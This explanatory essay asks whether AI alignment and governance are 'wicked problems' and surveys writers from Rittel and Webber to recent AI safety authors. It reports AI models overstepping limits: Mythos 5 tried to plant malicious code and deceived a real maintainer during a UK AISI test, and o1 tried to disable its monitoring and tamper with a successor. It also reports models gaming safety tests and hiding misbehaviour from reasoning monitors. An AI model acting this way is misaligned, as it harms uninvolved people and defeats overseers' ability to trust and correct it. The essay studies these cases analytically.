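# AI governance and alignment as a "wicked problem"

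## What is a wicked problem?

In planning and public policy, a wicked problem is one that nobody can definitively state or finish solving, and that every serious attempt to solve leaves with lasting consequences. The design theorist Horst Rittel and the city planner Melvin Webber gave the idea its standard form in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), which dealt with problems such as poverty, freeways and street crime. To call AI a wicked problem is to claim that societies will have to keep managing it, and keep arguing about what the problem is, without reaching a final answer. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) applies the phrase to the control of AI systems that automate AI research, where the requirements are hard to define, each attempted solution changes the problem, and no one can fully test a safeguard before relying on it.

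AI alignment is the task of making AI systems pursue what people intend or value. Writers differ on whether alignment includes deciding which people's intentions and values count. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use the term for the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. AI governance is the set of laws, institutions, standards and agreements that shape how people build and use AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also uses the term for the study of these. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of intellectual work. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) use a well-educated adult as the standard for comparison.

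### Tame problems and wicked ones

The term appeared in print six years before the paper, in *Wicked Problems*, a guest editorial by C. West Churchman (1967) in the journal *Management Science*. Churchman credited it to Rittel, who had suggested it at a recent Berkeley seminar for social problems that are ill-formulated, with confusing information and many clients and decision makers who hold conflicting values. "Wicked" referred to the mischievous, even evil quality of these problems, whose proposed solutions often turn out worse than the symptoms. Rittel did not say how common they were, but Churchman got the impression that all other problems belonged to the world of play, in which he included nursery school and academia.

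Rittel and Webber presented an early version of their paper to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in December 1969. By then many Americans had turned against the professionals who planned and ran their public services. People were protesting in the courts, in the streets and in election campaigns against highway routes, urban renewal, school programmes, policing and the conduct of welfare offices. This puzzled Rittel and Webber because these professions were only then becoming really competent. They argued that the professions had already solved the easy problems. Almost everybody had wanted paved streets and clean piped water, and efficiency was a fair measure of an engineer's work. The remaining problems concerned equity, or who gains and who loses from a plan, and a public made up of many groups with different aims did not agree on one answer. Planners had also begun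 to notice that an intervention in one part of a city has repercussions elsewhere.

A wicked problem, in Rittel and Webber's sense, has neither a clear task nor a clear finish. They contrasted it with tame problems, such as solving an equation, working out the structure of an unknown compound or finding checkmate in five moves, where people know what the task is and can tell when it is done. A tame problem can still be hard. Mathematicians may fail to prove a conjecture for a century while agreeing throughout on what would count as a proof. Rittel and Webber classed nearly all questions of public policy as wicked, from the siting of a freeway to a tax rate or a school curriculum. They concluded that people never solve social problems, and at best re-solve them "over and over again". They meant no moral reproach by the word "wicked", and compared such problems to a vicious circle and a tricky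 leprechaun.

### The ten properties

The first of Rittel and Webber's ten properties, on which several of the others depend, is that a wicked problem has no definitive formulation. For a tame problem, someone can write down in advance everything a competent solver needs to know. Rittel and Webber use poverty as an example of a problem where this fails. Suppose that poverty means low income. This may come from a weak economy or from a workforce short of skills. If the workforce lacks skills, the statement of the problem has to include the schools, and then someone has to say what is wrong with them. The cause may also be poor physical and mental health, in which case the statement has to include the health services.

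Each of these explanations of the cause implies a remedy. Describing poverty as partly a failure of mental health services implies improving those services, or opening community centres if a lack of them caused the failure. The facts an investigator needs therefore depend on the remedies they have in mind. A complete description of the problem would require a list, made in advance, of every conceivable remedy, which nobody has.

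For much the same reason, wicked problems have no stopping rule, meaning a criterion within the problem for when the work is finished, such as checkmate in a chess problem. Work on a wicked problem consists largely of coming to understand it, and there is no standard for having understood it well enough. The chains of cause and effect also run on indefinitely. A planner could therefore always do a little better with more effort. Planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience, and they declare the result good enough, which decision theorists call satisficing. Two planners with different budgets will stop at different places, and nothing in the problem itself shows that either was mistaken.

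A solution to a wicked problem also has no immediate or ultimate test. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can check a proposed checkmate on the spot, but a public programme has consequences over a practically unlimited period, and later harms may outweigh the early benefits so heavily that the community would have been better off never adopting it. A full appraisal would have to wait until the consequences had ended, and no one can trace all of them through every life they affect. A city can still count the accidents on a new road after a year, but the count does not settle whether the city should have built the road.

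This makes trial and error risky. Rittel and Webber called every solution to a wicked problem a one-shot operation because it has effects that nobody can undo. A lost game of chess rarely affects later games or people who do not play. By contrast, a city cannot build a freeway to see how it works and then easily correct it if it works badly, because the money has been spent and the road has already changed the lives of people nearby. An experimental curriculum likewise affects its pupils into adult life. Planners can try to repair the damage, but each repair also has irreversible effects. On this account, a trial matters because its effects last a long time and are hard to reverse. Both are matters of degree; for example, a city can withdraw a parking rule more easily than it can remove a freeway.

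Solutions to wicked problems are good or bad, not true or false, because many parties are entitled to judge them, their interests and values differ, and none has the authority to decide what is correct. There is also no complete list of possible solutions, and no set of rules fixes the permitted moves as in chess. For street crime, Rittel and Webber raised the possibility of disarming the police, repealing the laws that define the offences, and giving free loot to would-be thieves. Every wicked problem is also essentially unique, in that one difference between two cases may matter more than everything they share. A city that resembles San Francisco on paper may still go wrong by copying its subway, because the two cities' commuters have different habits.

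Any wicked problem can be seen as a symptom of another. Street crime may be a symptom of moral decay, poverty, or a lack of opportunity, and logic does not determine the level at which to tackle it. People also blame street crime on too few police, too many police, inadequate laws, or guns, and the explanation they choose determines the remedy. Evidence rarely settles which explanation is right. Suppose a city hires more officers, and arrests and offences both go up. Critics will conclude that a shortage of police was not the cause. Defenders can reply that offences would have risen further without the new officers, that an unusual influx of criminals distorted the figures, or that the effect needs more time. A scientist would look for a decisive experiment, but no one can rerun the same years without the new officers. "Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning" argues that people tend to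 pick the explanation that suits their intentions and the actions open to them.

The last property is that the planner has no right to be wrong. Scientists do not blame a colleague whose hypothesis fails an honest test, since science works by proposing hypotheses and trying to refute them. But planners' actions affect other people's lives, and planners are responsible for the results.

### Planning as argument

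Systems engineering textbooks divided a project into phases: understand the problem, gather information, analyse it, and work out a solution. The military and the space programme had used this method. Rittel wrote in *On the Planning Crisis* that it called for a rational, objective analyst who is detached from the problem and tries to grasp the whole system. Rittel and Webber called this the "first generation" of the systems approach and rejected it for wicked problems, arguing that nobody can first understand such a problem and then solve it. A planner who gathers information with no solution in mind cannot tell which information is relevant.

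Rittel and Webber thought the mathematical techniques of operations research could help only after the wicked part of a planning problem was done. An optimisation model needs a range of options to search, a set of constraints and a measure of performance. Choosing these is the wicked part, and the planner has to do it before the model can run. Finding the best option is then a tame problem. A planner who uses a model to find the cheapest route for a freeway has already assumed that the city wants a freeway and that cost is the thing to minimise.

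The "second generation" approach that Rittel and Webber proposed instead treats planning as argument. Participants keep making judgments and exposing them to criticism, and they gradually form a picture of the problem and the solution together. Rittel wanted the people affected by a plan to be actively involved, because knowledge about a wicked problem is spread among many people and no degree or office guarantees that its holder knows best. He called this the symmetry of ignorance. Rittel and Webber mostly left open how to run such an argument and how to end one, and others later developed working methods. They finished by conceding that they had no theory of the public good and no theory that would dispel wickedness.

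They were firmer about what planners should not do, and held that it is morally objectionable to treat a wicked problem as though it were tame, or to tame it prematurely. Churchman had already given a reason. Operations researchers, he wrote, carve off a piece of a wicked problem, find a rational and feasible solution to that piece, and leave the rest to somebody else, presumably a manager. The problem then seems less threatening but can still do harm. He proposed that whoever tames part of a wicked problem, but not the whole, is morally wrong, and admitted that this would seem ridiculous to colleagues whose teachers had told them to take on only feasible problems. He doubted that it was enough to tell the manager honestly that the solution was partial, since a large computer program and months of costly data collection will leave the manager with the impression that most of the problem is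 under control.

Rittel and Webber also objected to incrementalism, the doctrine that governments should improve matters bit by bit, because success at a low level can put the larger problem further out of reach. They gave the example of an organisation that computerises an administrative process. Costs fall and the work runs more smoothly, but the new system entrenches the existing structure, makes any later reorganisation more expensive, and gives power to the people who control the information, who may then resist changes to their own roles. This objection is hard to reconcile with the freeway argument, because if every attempt has irreversible effects, a small attempt should be safer than a large one. Rittel and Webber do not resolve this tension. They advise settling a problem at as high a level as possible, but acknowledge that the higher the level, the harder it becomes to do anything.

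### Super wicked problems

Levin, Cashore and colleagues (2012) wrote in *Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems* that the 1973 description arguably fits most policy problems. To distinguish cases like climate change, they used a narrower class that they had first named in 2007, the super wicked problem, which has four further features.

Time is running out to address climate change. In ordinary politics the losing side can try again, as American supporters of universal health care did under the Obama administration, with a different result from their defeat in 1993. Campaigners on climate change cannot count on another chance, because the damage grows while they wait and at some point becomes too late to stop or reverse. Compromise between governments cannot extend this deadline, which makes the one-shot property worse.

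Everyone who wants to end climate change also contributes to it through their own emissions. Much of this comes from ordinary life. Levin and colleagues attribute roughly 17 per cent of US carbon dioxide emissions to homes and 20 per cent to passenger vehicles. Climate change therefore differs from environmental disputes in which one side is identifiably to blame.

No central authority controls all the choices that matter. States have to coordinate with each other, and so do economic sectors and levels of government within each state. Even a strong global agreement would leave much of the work to separate programmes at different scales.

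Partly because of these conditions, policies discount the future irrationally. Discounting means giving a later cost or benefit less weight than a present one, and some of it is reasonable. Levin and colleagues were describing the irrational kind, in which people postpone action despite overwhelming evidence of risk because they expect acting to be easier later, then find that the immediate costs look as large as ever when the time comes. They compared it to smoking. A smoker who knows she will keep putting off quitting can pay someone on Monday to hide her cigarettes on Thursday, and they wanted climate policies that would bind later governments and voters in a similar way.

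## Who has called AI a wicked problem, and on what grounds?

Since at least 2018, several writers have applied these ideas to AI. Most apply them to AI governance, some to alignment or AI safety more broadly, and one to AGI itself.

### Entangled policy problems

In *Rethinking AI Strategy and Policy as Entangled Super Wicked Problems*, Gruetzemacher (2018) argued that AI governance, which he called strategy and policy, is a tangle of several super wicked problems. He sorted governance problems into three classes. Research on AI policy was slow at the time. A year earlier, Carrick Flynn, an AI policy researcher, had written that the field had too few well-defined questions and needed "disentanglement research" to produce some.

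The top class contains only policy for AGI, by which he meant AGI that can repeatedly improve itself. The next class contains the super wicked problems that come from narrow AI (systems built for particular tasks), such as mass job losses and the military use of AI. The bottom class contains "ancillary" problems such as algorithmic accountability and the automation of healthcare systems. He considered these ordinary wicked problems and set them aside because he thought they matter much less to the future of humanity. He gave little argument for this ranking.

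The classes are entangled because trouble in one spreads to another. A state might use tiny military drones to spy on a rival's AGI project and steal from it. Mass unemployment might bring populists to power who abandon earlier agreements on AI safety. Gruetzemacher also suggested that choosing a desirable future for all of humanity is arguably another super wicked problem, entangled with AGI policy. Some writers would count that choice as part of alignment. Gruetzemacher thought that so much entanglement might justify a new category, the "super, super wicked problem", but did not insist on the name.

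To show that the label fits, he checked AGI, job loss and military AI against the four features that Levin and colleagues had identified in climate change.

| Feature | AGI | Job loss from automation | Military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time is running out | Most experts expect AGI within 100 years, but the date is very uncertain | 47 per cent of US jobs face a high risk of automation within two decades | The US military already uses autonomous drones and spends billions a year on developing such weapons |
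| No central authority exists | No intergovernmental body works on safe AGI, and private, charitable and academic groups coordinate poorly | No intergovernmental body deals with mass job loss, and there are few incentives to slow automation | No intergovernmental body focuses on military AI, though states are discussing it under a UN weapons convention |
| Those seeking to end the problem also cause it | Part of what people spend on AI helps companies to make more money from it | A country that restricts automation hurts its own economy | States want to develop the weapons fully before they accept limits |
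| People discount the future irrationally | The forerunners of AGI will improve life, so people are unlikely to delay them | Consumers and politicians act on short-term benefits | Policymakers put strategic advantage ahead of long-term welfare |

The third row is the least convincing. The entry for AGI is like the case of climate campaigners who produce emissions themselves, since customers who worry about AGI may still pay the companies building it. But the entries for jobs and weapons describe competitive pressure, which keeps countries automating or arming whether or not they want to stop.

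The AGI column mostly still holds in late 2026, and the deadline is much closer. Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports that Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50 per cent. Other forecasters expect a longer wait. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave 2050 for a broader milestone, assuming it comes this century.

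Some of the people who want AI to slow down are also building it. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies over their leaders' public support for a slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that rivals could hold safety talks. Asking one government for such a waiver is far from having a central authority. Irrational discounting is harder to judge. Development has continued, as Gruetzemacher predicted, but a leader who calls for a slowdown and keeps competing may see the danger clearly and fear being overtaken.

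Gruetzemacher thought that AI differs from climate change in two ways. First, nobody knows when the main developments in AI will arrive, which he considered a new difficulty even for super wicked problems. Second, and perhaps more significantly in his view, everyone benefits from cooperating on the climate, but some parties do not benefit from cooperating on AI. He did not develop this second point, and its claim about the climate is too simple, since a country that lives by exporting oil may lose from a successful agreement. The claim about AI is stronger. A military or commercial lead in AI is valuable because rivals lack it, so a state that agrees to hold back gives up a real advantage. This reasoning fails if the danger is an AI system that nobody can control, because such a system would also harm the country that built it. How far AI differs from climate change therefore depends on which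 danger a government takes most seriously.

### Fast technology and economic power

Marchant (2020), in *Governance of Emerging Technologies as a Wicked Problem*, applied the term to the governance of emerging technologies in general, including AI. He argued that governing any emerging technology is complex and uncertain and involves diverse interests, and that no single best approach exists. Governments have a collection of second-best tools, which overlap and sometimes compete. He attributed much of the difficulty to technologies now developing faster than traditional forms of governance can follow.

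The rapid pace of technological change is a good reason to expect rules to go out of date. It does not make a problem wicked in Rittel and Webber's sense, because rules can lag behind a technology even when everyone agrees on their purpose. For example, antivirus companies are always catching up with new viruses, but hardly anyone disputes what they should be doing. The argument from pace also applies to every new technology, so it gives no reason to think that AI is harder to govern than the others.

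Anita Gurumurthy and Nandini Chami, of the Indian organisation IT for Change, attributed the difficulty to the economy in *The wicked problem of AI governance* (2019), written for the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation. In their account, the pursuit of profit shapes what AI is and how companies use it. AI in turn drives an economy organised around large online platforms, which worsens the already unequal relationship between richer and poorer countries. They argued that existing analysis had missed this shift in power.

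Here too, the wicked problem is governance, and the argument resembles Rittel and Webber's claim that any wicked problem can be seen as a symptom of another. If Gurumurthy and Chami are right, a rule against biased hiring software treats a symptom but not its cause. Their diagnosis is politically contested, as a diagnosis of street crime would be. It also applies less to alignment, because a government laboratory with no shareholders would still have to get its AI systems to do what it intended.

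### Complex systems

Dan Hendrycks, a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, based his case on the theory of complex systems. In his textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, he contrasted these systems with a watch, which is complicated but works in a way that an expert can fully describe and predict. The parts of a complex system affect each other so much that nobody can predict the behaviour of the whole just by studying its structure.

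Hendrycks put AI models in this category. Language models, for example, suddenly became able to do three-digit arithmetic when developers trained them with more computing power and made no other significant changes. He also included the societies that use AI, which can react against attempts to change them. In 1989, for example, Mexico City began barring each car from the roads on certain days, based on the last digit of its number plate. Some residents bought an extra car, often an old and dirty one, and emissions rose above their original level.

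The textbook divides challenges into puzzles, problems and wicked problems. A sudoku is a puzzle because it has one right answer and the solver has all the information from the start. Repairing a car is a problem because the mechanic may have to investigate and may find several possible repairs, but it is clear when the car is working again. Wicked problems arise in complex systems, often with a social element, and people may never be able to say that they have solved them. Hendrycks classed AI safety as a wicked problem. He was concerned with both the behaviour of AI systems and their place in society, so the classification covers alignment and much of governance.

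Hendrycks's grounds differ from those of Rittel and Webber, who put more weight on the fact that members of the public want different things. The difference matters because people can ask a tame question about a complex system. Hendrycks used drug trials to illustrate how researchers learn about complex systems such as the human body. A trial can show whether a drug lowers blood pressure. Complexity makes the answer hard to predict, but everyone can still agree on what the question is.

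Hendrycks also expected AI safety to need some trial and error, which Rittel and Webber thought wicked problems do not allow. He accepted that an attempt could be costly and have unforeseen consequences, but wrote that trying a solution is often the only way to find out whether it helps.

The position paper *AI Must Become Planet-Centered, Not Just Human-Centered* (2026) locates wicked problems in the social and environmental settings where people use AI. It argues that AI fails in these settings because its assumptions do not hold there, or because its developers chose too narrow an objective and overlooked the side effects. A system may do well on its assigned task and still cause harm through its interactions with its surroundings, and an evaluation of the task will not detect that harm. In this view, AI is an intervention in a wicked problem and can go wrong, as Mexico City's driving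 ban did.

### Alignment as upkeep

Nate Sharpe made the clearest case for calling alignment wicked in *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake* (2025), an essay on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. He objected to the idea that a clever team will publish the solution to alignment and everyone else will implement it, and compared this to expecting a paper that solves geopolitical stability. He credited the description of AI safety as a wicked problem to Hendrycks, and through him to Rittel and Webber.

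Part of his argument concerns whose wishes an AGI should follow. Sharpe considered five candidates and found trouble with each:

- Individual users may want harmful things, or simply flattery. In 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw an update to its model GPT-4o because training on users' approval had made it too eager to please.
- Companies would pursue profit or engagement at other people's expense.
- A democratic majority may oppress minorities.
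- AI developers are a small and unrepresentative group.
- An objective morality, or what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed, may not exist or may be impossible to specify. If people asked an AGI to work it out, they could trust the answer only if the AGI was already aligned.

Sharpe also argued that both the AGI and the people it serves will keep changing. He compared alignment to raising children, staying married and running an economy, all of which need continual adjustment. He added that he struggles to keep his ten-year-olds aligned with his values even though he is more powerful than they are, whereas an AGI would be smarter and faster than the people trying to guide it.

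The disagreement over whose values to follow is better evidence of wickedness than the need for upkeep, and much closer to what Rittel and Webber had in mind. A problem isn't wicked just because it needs upkeep. Water pipes always need maintenance, but Rittel and Webber counted clean piped water as a solved problem because almost everybody wanted it.

Some readers thought that Sharpe had misread the phrase "solving alignment". A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the essay also appeared, asked why a system that was generally good at managing, maintaining and negotiating would not itself be the solution. An engineer can finish designing a thermostat that will keep adjusting the temperature indefinitely. In this narrower technical sense, solving alignment means building a system that can withstand rivals while acting in the interests of some chosen party. The choice of party is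 either a separate question or already settled in favour of the fifth candidate on the list. The commenter conceded that this meaning was "arguably useless" and still called the problem wicked, because it involves intelligent adversaries and a moving target.

A reply on LessWrong challenged the claim that nobody can agree on whom AI should serve. Most societies let capable adults run their own lives as long as they do not seriously harm others, and most AI companies' usage policies follow roughly the same rule. This rule is workable for a chatbot, but it is less helpful where people disagree about what counts as harm or where an AI system has to make one decision for everybody.

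### AGI itself

Doker (2025), in *The Wicked Nature of AGI*, went through Rittel and Webber's ten properties of wicked problems and concluded that AGI has all of them. Writing for regulators, she argued that a system able to learn in any field and set its own goals would not fit the model behind the European Union's AI Act, which treats AI as a product with foreseeable uses and risks. She called AGI itself a wicked problem, in its nature as well as its effects, but much of her evidence concerns the attempt to govern it. She follows Rittel and Webber's 1973 text most closely when discussing governance.

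Doker used alignment to show that solutions to wicked problems are good or bad, not true or false, since someone must decide whose values to encode. In MIT's Moral Machine experiment, people around the world judged moral dilemmas involving self-driving cars. Their preference for saving the young over the old varied greatly between regions, but they agreed more on putting people before animals. A wicked problem also has many explanations, and this property fits AGI well. AGI may look like a technical problem of better algorithms, an economic problem about jobs, or a political problem about who controls it, and each description suggests a different remedy. Rittel and Webber had made the same argument about street crime.

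Doker found no complete list of solutions either. Between 2016 and 2021, governments and companies relied mainly on ethical guidelines. The EU has since passed its AI Act and the Council of Europe has adopted a treaty, while Japan has kept to voluntary guidance. She described AGI as a symptom of commercial and scientific ambition, and bias in existing AI as a symptom of human prejudice. To illustrate the lack of a final test, she imagined an AGI that at first makes a health service more efficient and only later turns out to have neglected some groups of patients. She argued that regulators have no right to be wrong, because future generations will live with the results.

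Other parts of her reading depart from the original. Doker relied mainly on the lack of an agreed definition of AGI for the property that a wicked problem has no definitive formulation. Rittel and Webber meant that how people state a wicked problem depends on the remedies they have in mind. People could agree on a definition of AGI and still disagree about what problem it poses. But Doker came close to the original meaning when she noted that an engineer and an ethicist will describe that problem differently and so look for different solutions.

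The largest departure concerns the stopping rule. Doker first defined the property correctly, but then applied it to the technology. She argued that the development of AGI has no natural end because researchers will keep improving it, and it may also improve itself and resist being switched off. As evidence, she cited Apollo Research's tests of OpenAI's model o1, in which the model was told to achieve a goal at all costs. It tried to disable its monitoring in 5 per cent of cases and to tamper with a successor model in 2 per cent.

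Rittel and Webber used "no stopping rule" to mean that the people working on a problem have no criterion for being finished. Firefighters may be unable to stop a forest fire, but they know what it would mean to put it out. Governments, by contrast, could halt all work on AGI and still argue about whether they had governed AI well. An AI system's resistance to shutdown is evidence of danger, but it does not bear on whether the problem has a stopping rule.

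Doker also applied two other properties differently from the 1973 paper. She called AGI unique because humanity has never met an intelligence equal to its own, but in the 1973 paper even a familiar kind of problem, such as planning a city's subway, counts as unique. She extended the one-shot property to decisions that an AGI might make, which could be irreversible but are not attempts to solve the problem. Her other example, the EU's choice to leave AGI out of its AI Act, fits the property better. She argued that this choice will have lasting effects because other countries copy EU law. A bill submitted to Turkey's parliament in 2024 already drew on the Act.

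Doker wrote that nobody had yet applied the theory of wicked problems to AGI or its governance. Gruetzemacher had done so seven years earlier, with AGI policy as his top class. Doker's bibliography includes Marchant but not Gruetzemacher. Socitm, a British association for public-sector technology workers, had already used the same property-by-property method for AI and big data in *Harnessing artificial intelligence and big data* (2021). The report argued, among other things, that the data given to an AI system can change in breadth and quality, so policymakers face an evolving set of problems.

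This suggests that these writers have built little on each other's work. Sharpe borrowed from Hendrycks, and Doker from Marchant, but most writers started the comparison afresh. Doker therefore did not test Gruetzemacher's four features against seven more years of AI development, or address his argument that some parties lose by cooperating. The number of writers who call AI wicked is also weak evidence that it is, since they apply the word to different things for different reasons.

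## Do AI alignment and AI governance fit the description?

The answer depends on which task people mean. Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds. Its engineers have to make the agent meet a stated target, such as never paying out more than £50 without a manager's approval. Somebody has to choose that target and decide how far the agent should favour the shop over its customers. Governments have to decide whether shops may use such agents at all, and who pays when one goes wrong. Writers on alignment may mean the engineers' task, the choice of target or both. The engineers' task is much closer to a tame problem than the others are. Four of the ten properties of wicked problems show the difference: they have no definitive formulation, no stopping rule and no test of a solution, and each attempt at solving them is one-shot.

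### Stating the problem

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) does not use the word "wicked", but it makes some of the best arguments for applying the word to alignment. It argues that "human values" do not give developers a single, fixed target. People disagree about what the target should be. Even where they agree, developers have to infer what people want from their behavior, which is incomplete evidence. What people want also changes, and AI may contribute to the change. People who spend a lot of time with AI agents may become more willing to let them act independently, and would then judge the agents by looser standards. If so, trying to solve the alignment problem also changes it.

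The same difficulty appears in quite small tasks. Großmann described an attempt to remove gender stereotypes from the word associations a computer had learned. The researchers wanted to break the link between "receptionist" and "female" but keep the one between "queen" and "female". They had to judge which links were prejudice and which were part of a word's meaning, and more data on how people use the words would not have settled the question.

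In *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024) took the opposite view. They reviewed research up to January 2023 on ten problems that people would need to solve for AI to have turned out well by 2050, and argued that these problems are not wicked if they are stated realistically and precisely. They separated facts from values, and argued that a problem mostly about facts should have a near-optimal solution if people agree on how to score the results. Overcoming the technical limits of current AI is such a problem, because researchers agree on ways to tell whether a new system can do something that older ones could not.

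They conceded that problems involving human values are better candidates for wickedness, and they included both governance and alignment with human goals in this group. A technology that helps informed voters control AI is progress in governance only for people who want democracy. A ruling elite that wants to use AI to watch its citizens would welcome quite different inventions. Their list has a separate entry for making AI systems perform reliably, which is close to the engineers' task, and they did not name it among the problems that involve values.

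This dissent is convincing about the engineers' task, but it assumes that people have already agreed on how to score the results. Rittel and Webber thought reaching that agreement was the wicked part, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks.

In practice, engineers cannot always leave the choice of target to others. If the shop rewards its agent for closing complaints quickly, the agent may learn to wear customers down until they give up. Großmann cited evidence that training a system harder on an imperfect measure at first improves the results people care about and then makes them worse. Engineers who discover this have to ask whoever set the target what they really wanted.

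The problem of governance is harder still to formulate, because AI can cause trouble even when each system does what its user asked. Submitting hundreds of comments to a public consultation used to take a lot of work. AI agents make it easy, and could overwhelm an office that expected people to write their own. The problem might be the agents, the people who use them or the way the office runs its consultations. As with street crime, each description of the problem implies a remedy. Someone who blames the agents will want to limit what they can send, while someone who blames the procedure will want to redesign it.

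### Knowing when to stop

Großmann accepted that developers can meet narrow, well-specified targets under restricted conditions. The refund limit is an easy case because ordinary software outside the AI model can block any payment above £50.

A broader target, such as never deceiving a customer, has to hold in situations that nobody has foreseen. Großmann argued that developers cannot in general guarantee this. He cited proofs that checking even simple properties of some common neural networks can take an impractical amount of computing as the networks grow. He also cited proofs that no finite number of tests can generally certify a system's behaviour over an unlimited range of inputs. These are worst-case results, as he acknowledged, and do not rule out guarantees for particular systems. A proposal called guaranteed safe AI would combine a model of the world, a safety specification and a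 program that checks the AI system against both. But the guarantee would be only as good as the specification and the model.

These results show that alignment is hard, but not that it is wicked. Mathematicians can state exactly which tasks no general procedure can do. Similar limits apply to ordinary software, including the software that flies aircraft, and engineers work within them by agreeing on how often a system may fail.

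How often an AI system may fail is a question of values, and it is pressing because AI is used so widely. An agent that deceives the customer in one conversation in a million will deceive ten people a day if it handles ten million conversations daily. Großmann added that failures may spread if AI systems copy themselves or influence each other. Once somebody has set an acceptable rate, engineers have a target, even if other people still dispute it.

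There is another reason regulators' work is never finished. Großmann argued that a group of aligned systems can still do harm, so approving each system separately is not enough. In one experiment he cited, researchers built organisations out of several AI agents, using models that Anthropic had trained to follow a written set of principles. The organisations met business goals more effectively than single agents did, but their solutions followed the ethical principles less well. He admitted that neither this study nor similar ones had shown the individual agents to be perfectly aligned, so they do not prove that a group of perfectly aligned agents can do harm.

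His example of predictive policing makes the point better, although the software is much simpler. A program sends officers to the districts with the most recorded crime. The officers record more crime there because that is where they are, and the program then sends even more officers. Researchers have shown that this loop can run out of control even if the officers accurately record the crime they find. A regulator who checked only the program's accuracy would miss the problem.

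### Testing a solution

The shop can find out immediately whether its agent has broken the refund limit, but testing is less reliable when a system may behave differently because of the test. Großmann cited a study in which researchers trained models on texts describing how safety evaluations work. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, which suggests that a good score can partly reflect familiarity with the tests. Other researchers found that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can lead it to conceal misbehaviour. Rittel and Webber were not describing this kind of difficulty. It is a gap in knowledge that better methods might narrow, whatever people's values are.

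Judging a target by its eventual consequences raises the older difficulty that consequences have no end date. Großmann imagined an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. By the intentions and knowledge of the time, the system would have been aligned. If transformers later caused severe harm, anyone judging by results would have to call it misaligned. He preferred to judge alignment by a target that people fix in advance, much as courts judge negligence by what a person could have known at the time. This gives engineers a test they can complete, but a system can pass it and still do great harm.

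Tests of governance are weaker, because no one can compare the European Union under its AI Act with the same countries over the same years without it. Comparisons with countries that chose different rules help, but those countries differ in many other ways.

### Two meanings of "one-shot"

Rittel and Webber called an attempt to solve a wicked problem one-shot because it leaves traces that nobody can remove. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a different claim, that people must get alignment right on the first critical try. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), he argued that researchers can fail and try again with weak systems, but that the first failure with a dangerously intelligent system would kill everyone and leave nobody to learn from it.

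Bomb disposal is one-shot in Yudkowsky's sense, but it is a tame problem because everyone agrees on what the technician is trying to do, and it is soon obvious whether she has done it. Yudkowsky thinks of alignment in a similar way. He wrote that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. No textbook could make a wicked problem solvable in this way, because its readers would still disagree about what they wanted.

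His claim could therefore be true even if alignment is not wicked. It depends on whether methods that work on weaker systems fail on much stronger ones without enough warning. If AI systems become dangerous gradually and their early failures are survivable, developers will have more than one chance.

Much of AI engineers' daily work is hardly one-shot in Rittel and Webber's sense. The position paper *AI Must Become Planet-Centered* explains the one-shot property as the lack of a sandbox, a protected setting for controlled experiments. AI developers have sandboxes, since they can train a model, test it on an isolated computer, and train it again. The property starts to matter when the model is released. A company can withdraw a chatbot from its own website, but it cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. Großmann cited evidence that others can remove such a model's safety training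 fairly easily.

Doker's example from governance was the EU's decision to leave AGI out of the AI Act. This decision was less final than it sounds. The Act has rules for general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for the most powerful ones, which lawmakers added during negotiations. The Act also allows the European Commission to update parts of it, such as the list of high-risk uses, without a new law. In November 2025, little more than a year after the Act came into force, the Commission proposed amending it to postpone the rules for high-risk systems.

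Lawmakers get more than one attempt, but each attempt has lasting effects. The Act exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless their makers later change the design significantly, so postponing the rules increases the number of systems that may never have to comply. The EU also cannot amend laws that other countries have modelled on EU law. These effects are of the kind Rittel and Webber described, although they are easier to live with than a badly placed freeway.

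### A test that went wrong

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, gave several models hacking exercises to measure their abilities. According to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), some of them took action against real people not involved in the evaluation. In the most serious case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used deception to pressure its maintainer. The attempt failed, and AISI found no real-world harm. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

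The behaviour had several possible explanations, each with its own remedy. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some safety filters, and it accepted that its choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree" (Bot Mutiny, *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test*, 2026). If the test's design was to blame, the remedy is a more secure test, and AISI no longer gives models internet access by default.

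The fault may also lie in how Anthropic trained the model. When Anthropic assessed other cybersecurity incidents, it searched Mythos 5's training for the source of the model's biased reasoning and could not find a single root cause. Or the model may have mistaken real people for part of the exercise. According to AISI's technical report, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, it is uncertain how far the model had recognised that they were real.

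So far the case looks wicked, because the explanations compete, as they do for street crime, and the test affected someone who had never agreed to take part. But AISI could run the events again, which is impossible with street crime. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the exercise as a simulation. They found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications for this were invalid.

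The researchers also compared what Mythos 5 did in a situation with what it said when asked about that situation directly. It often attacked even where it said that attacking would harm real people.

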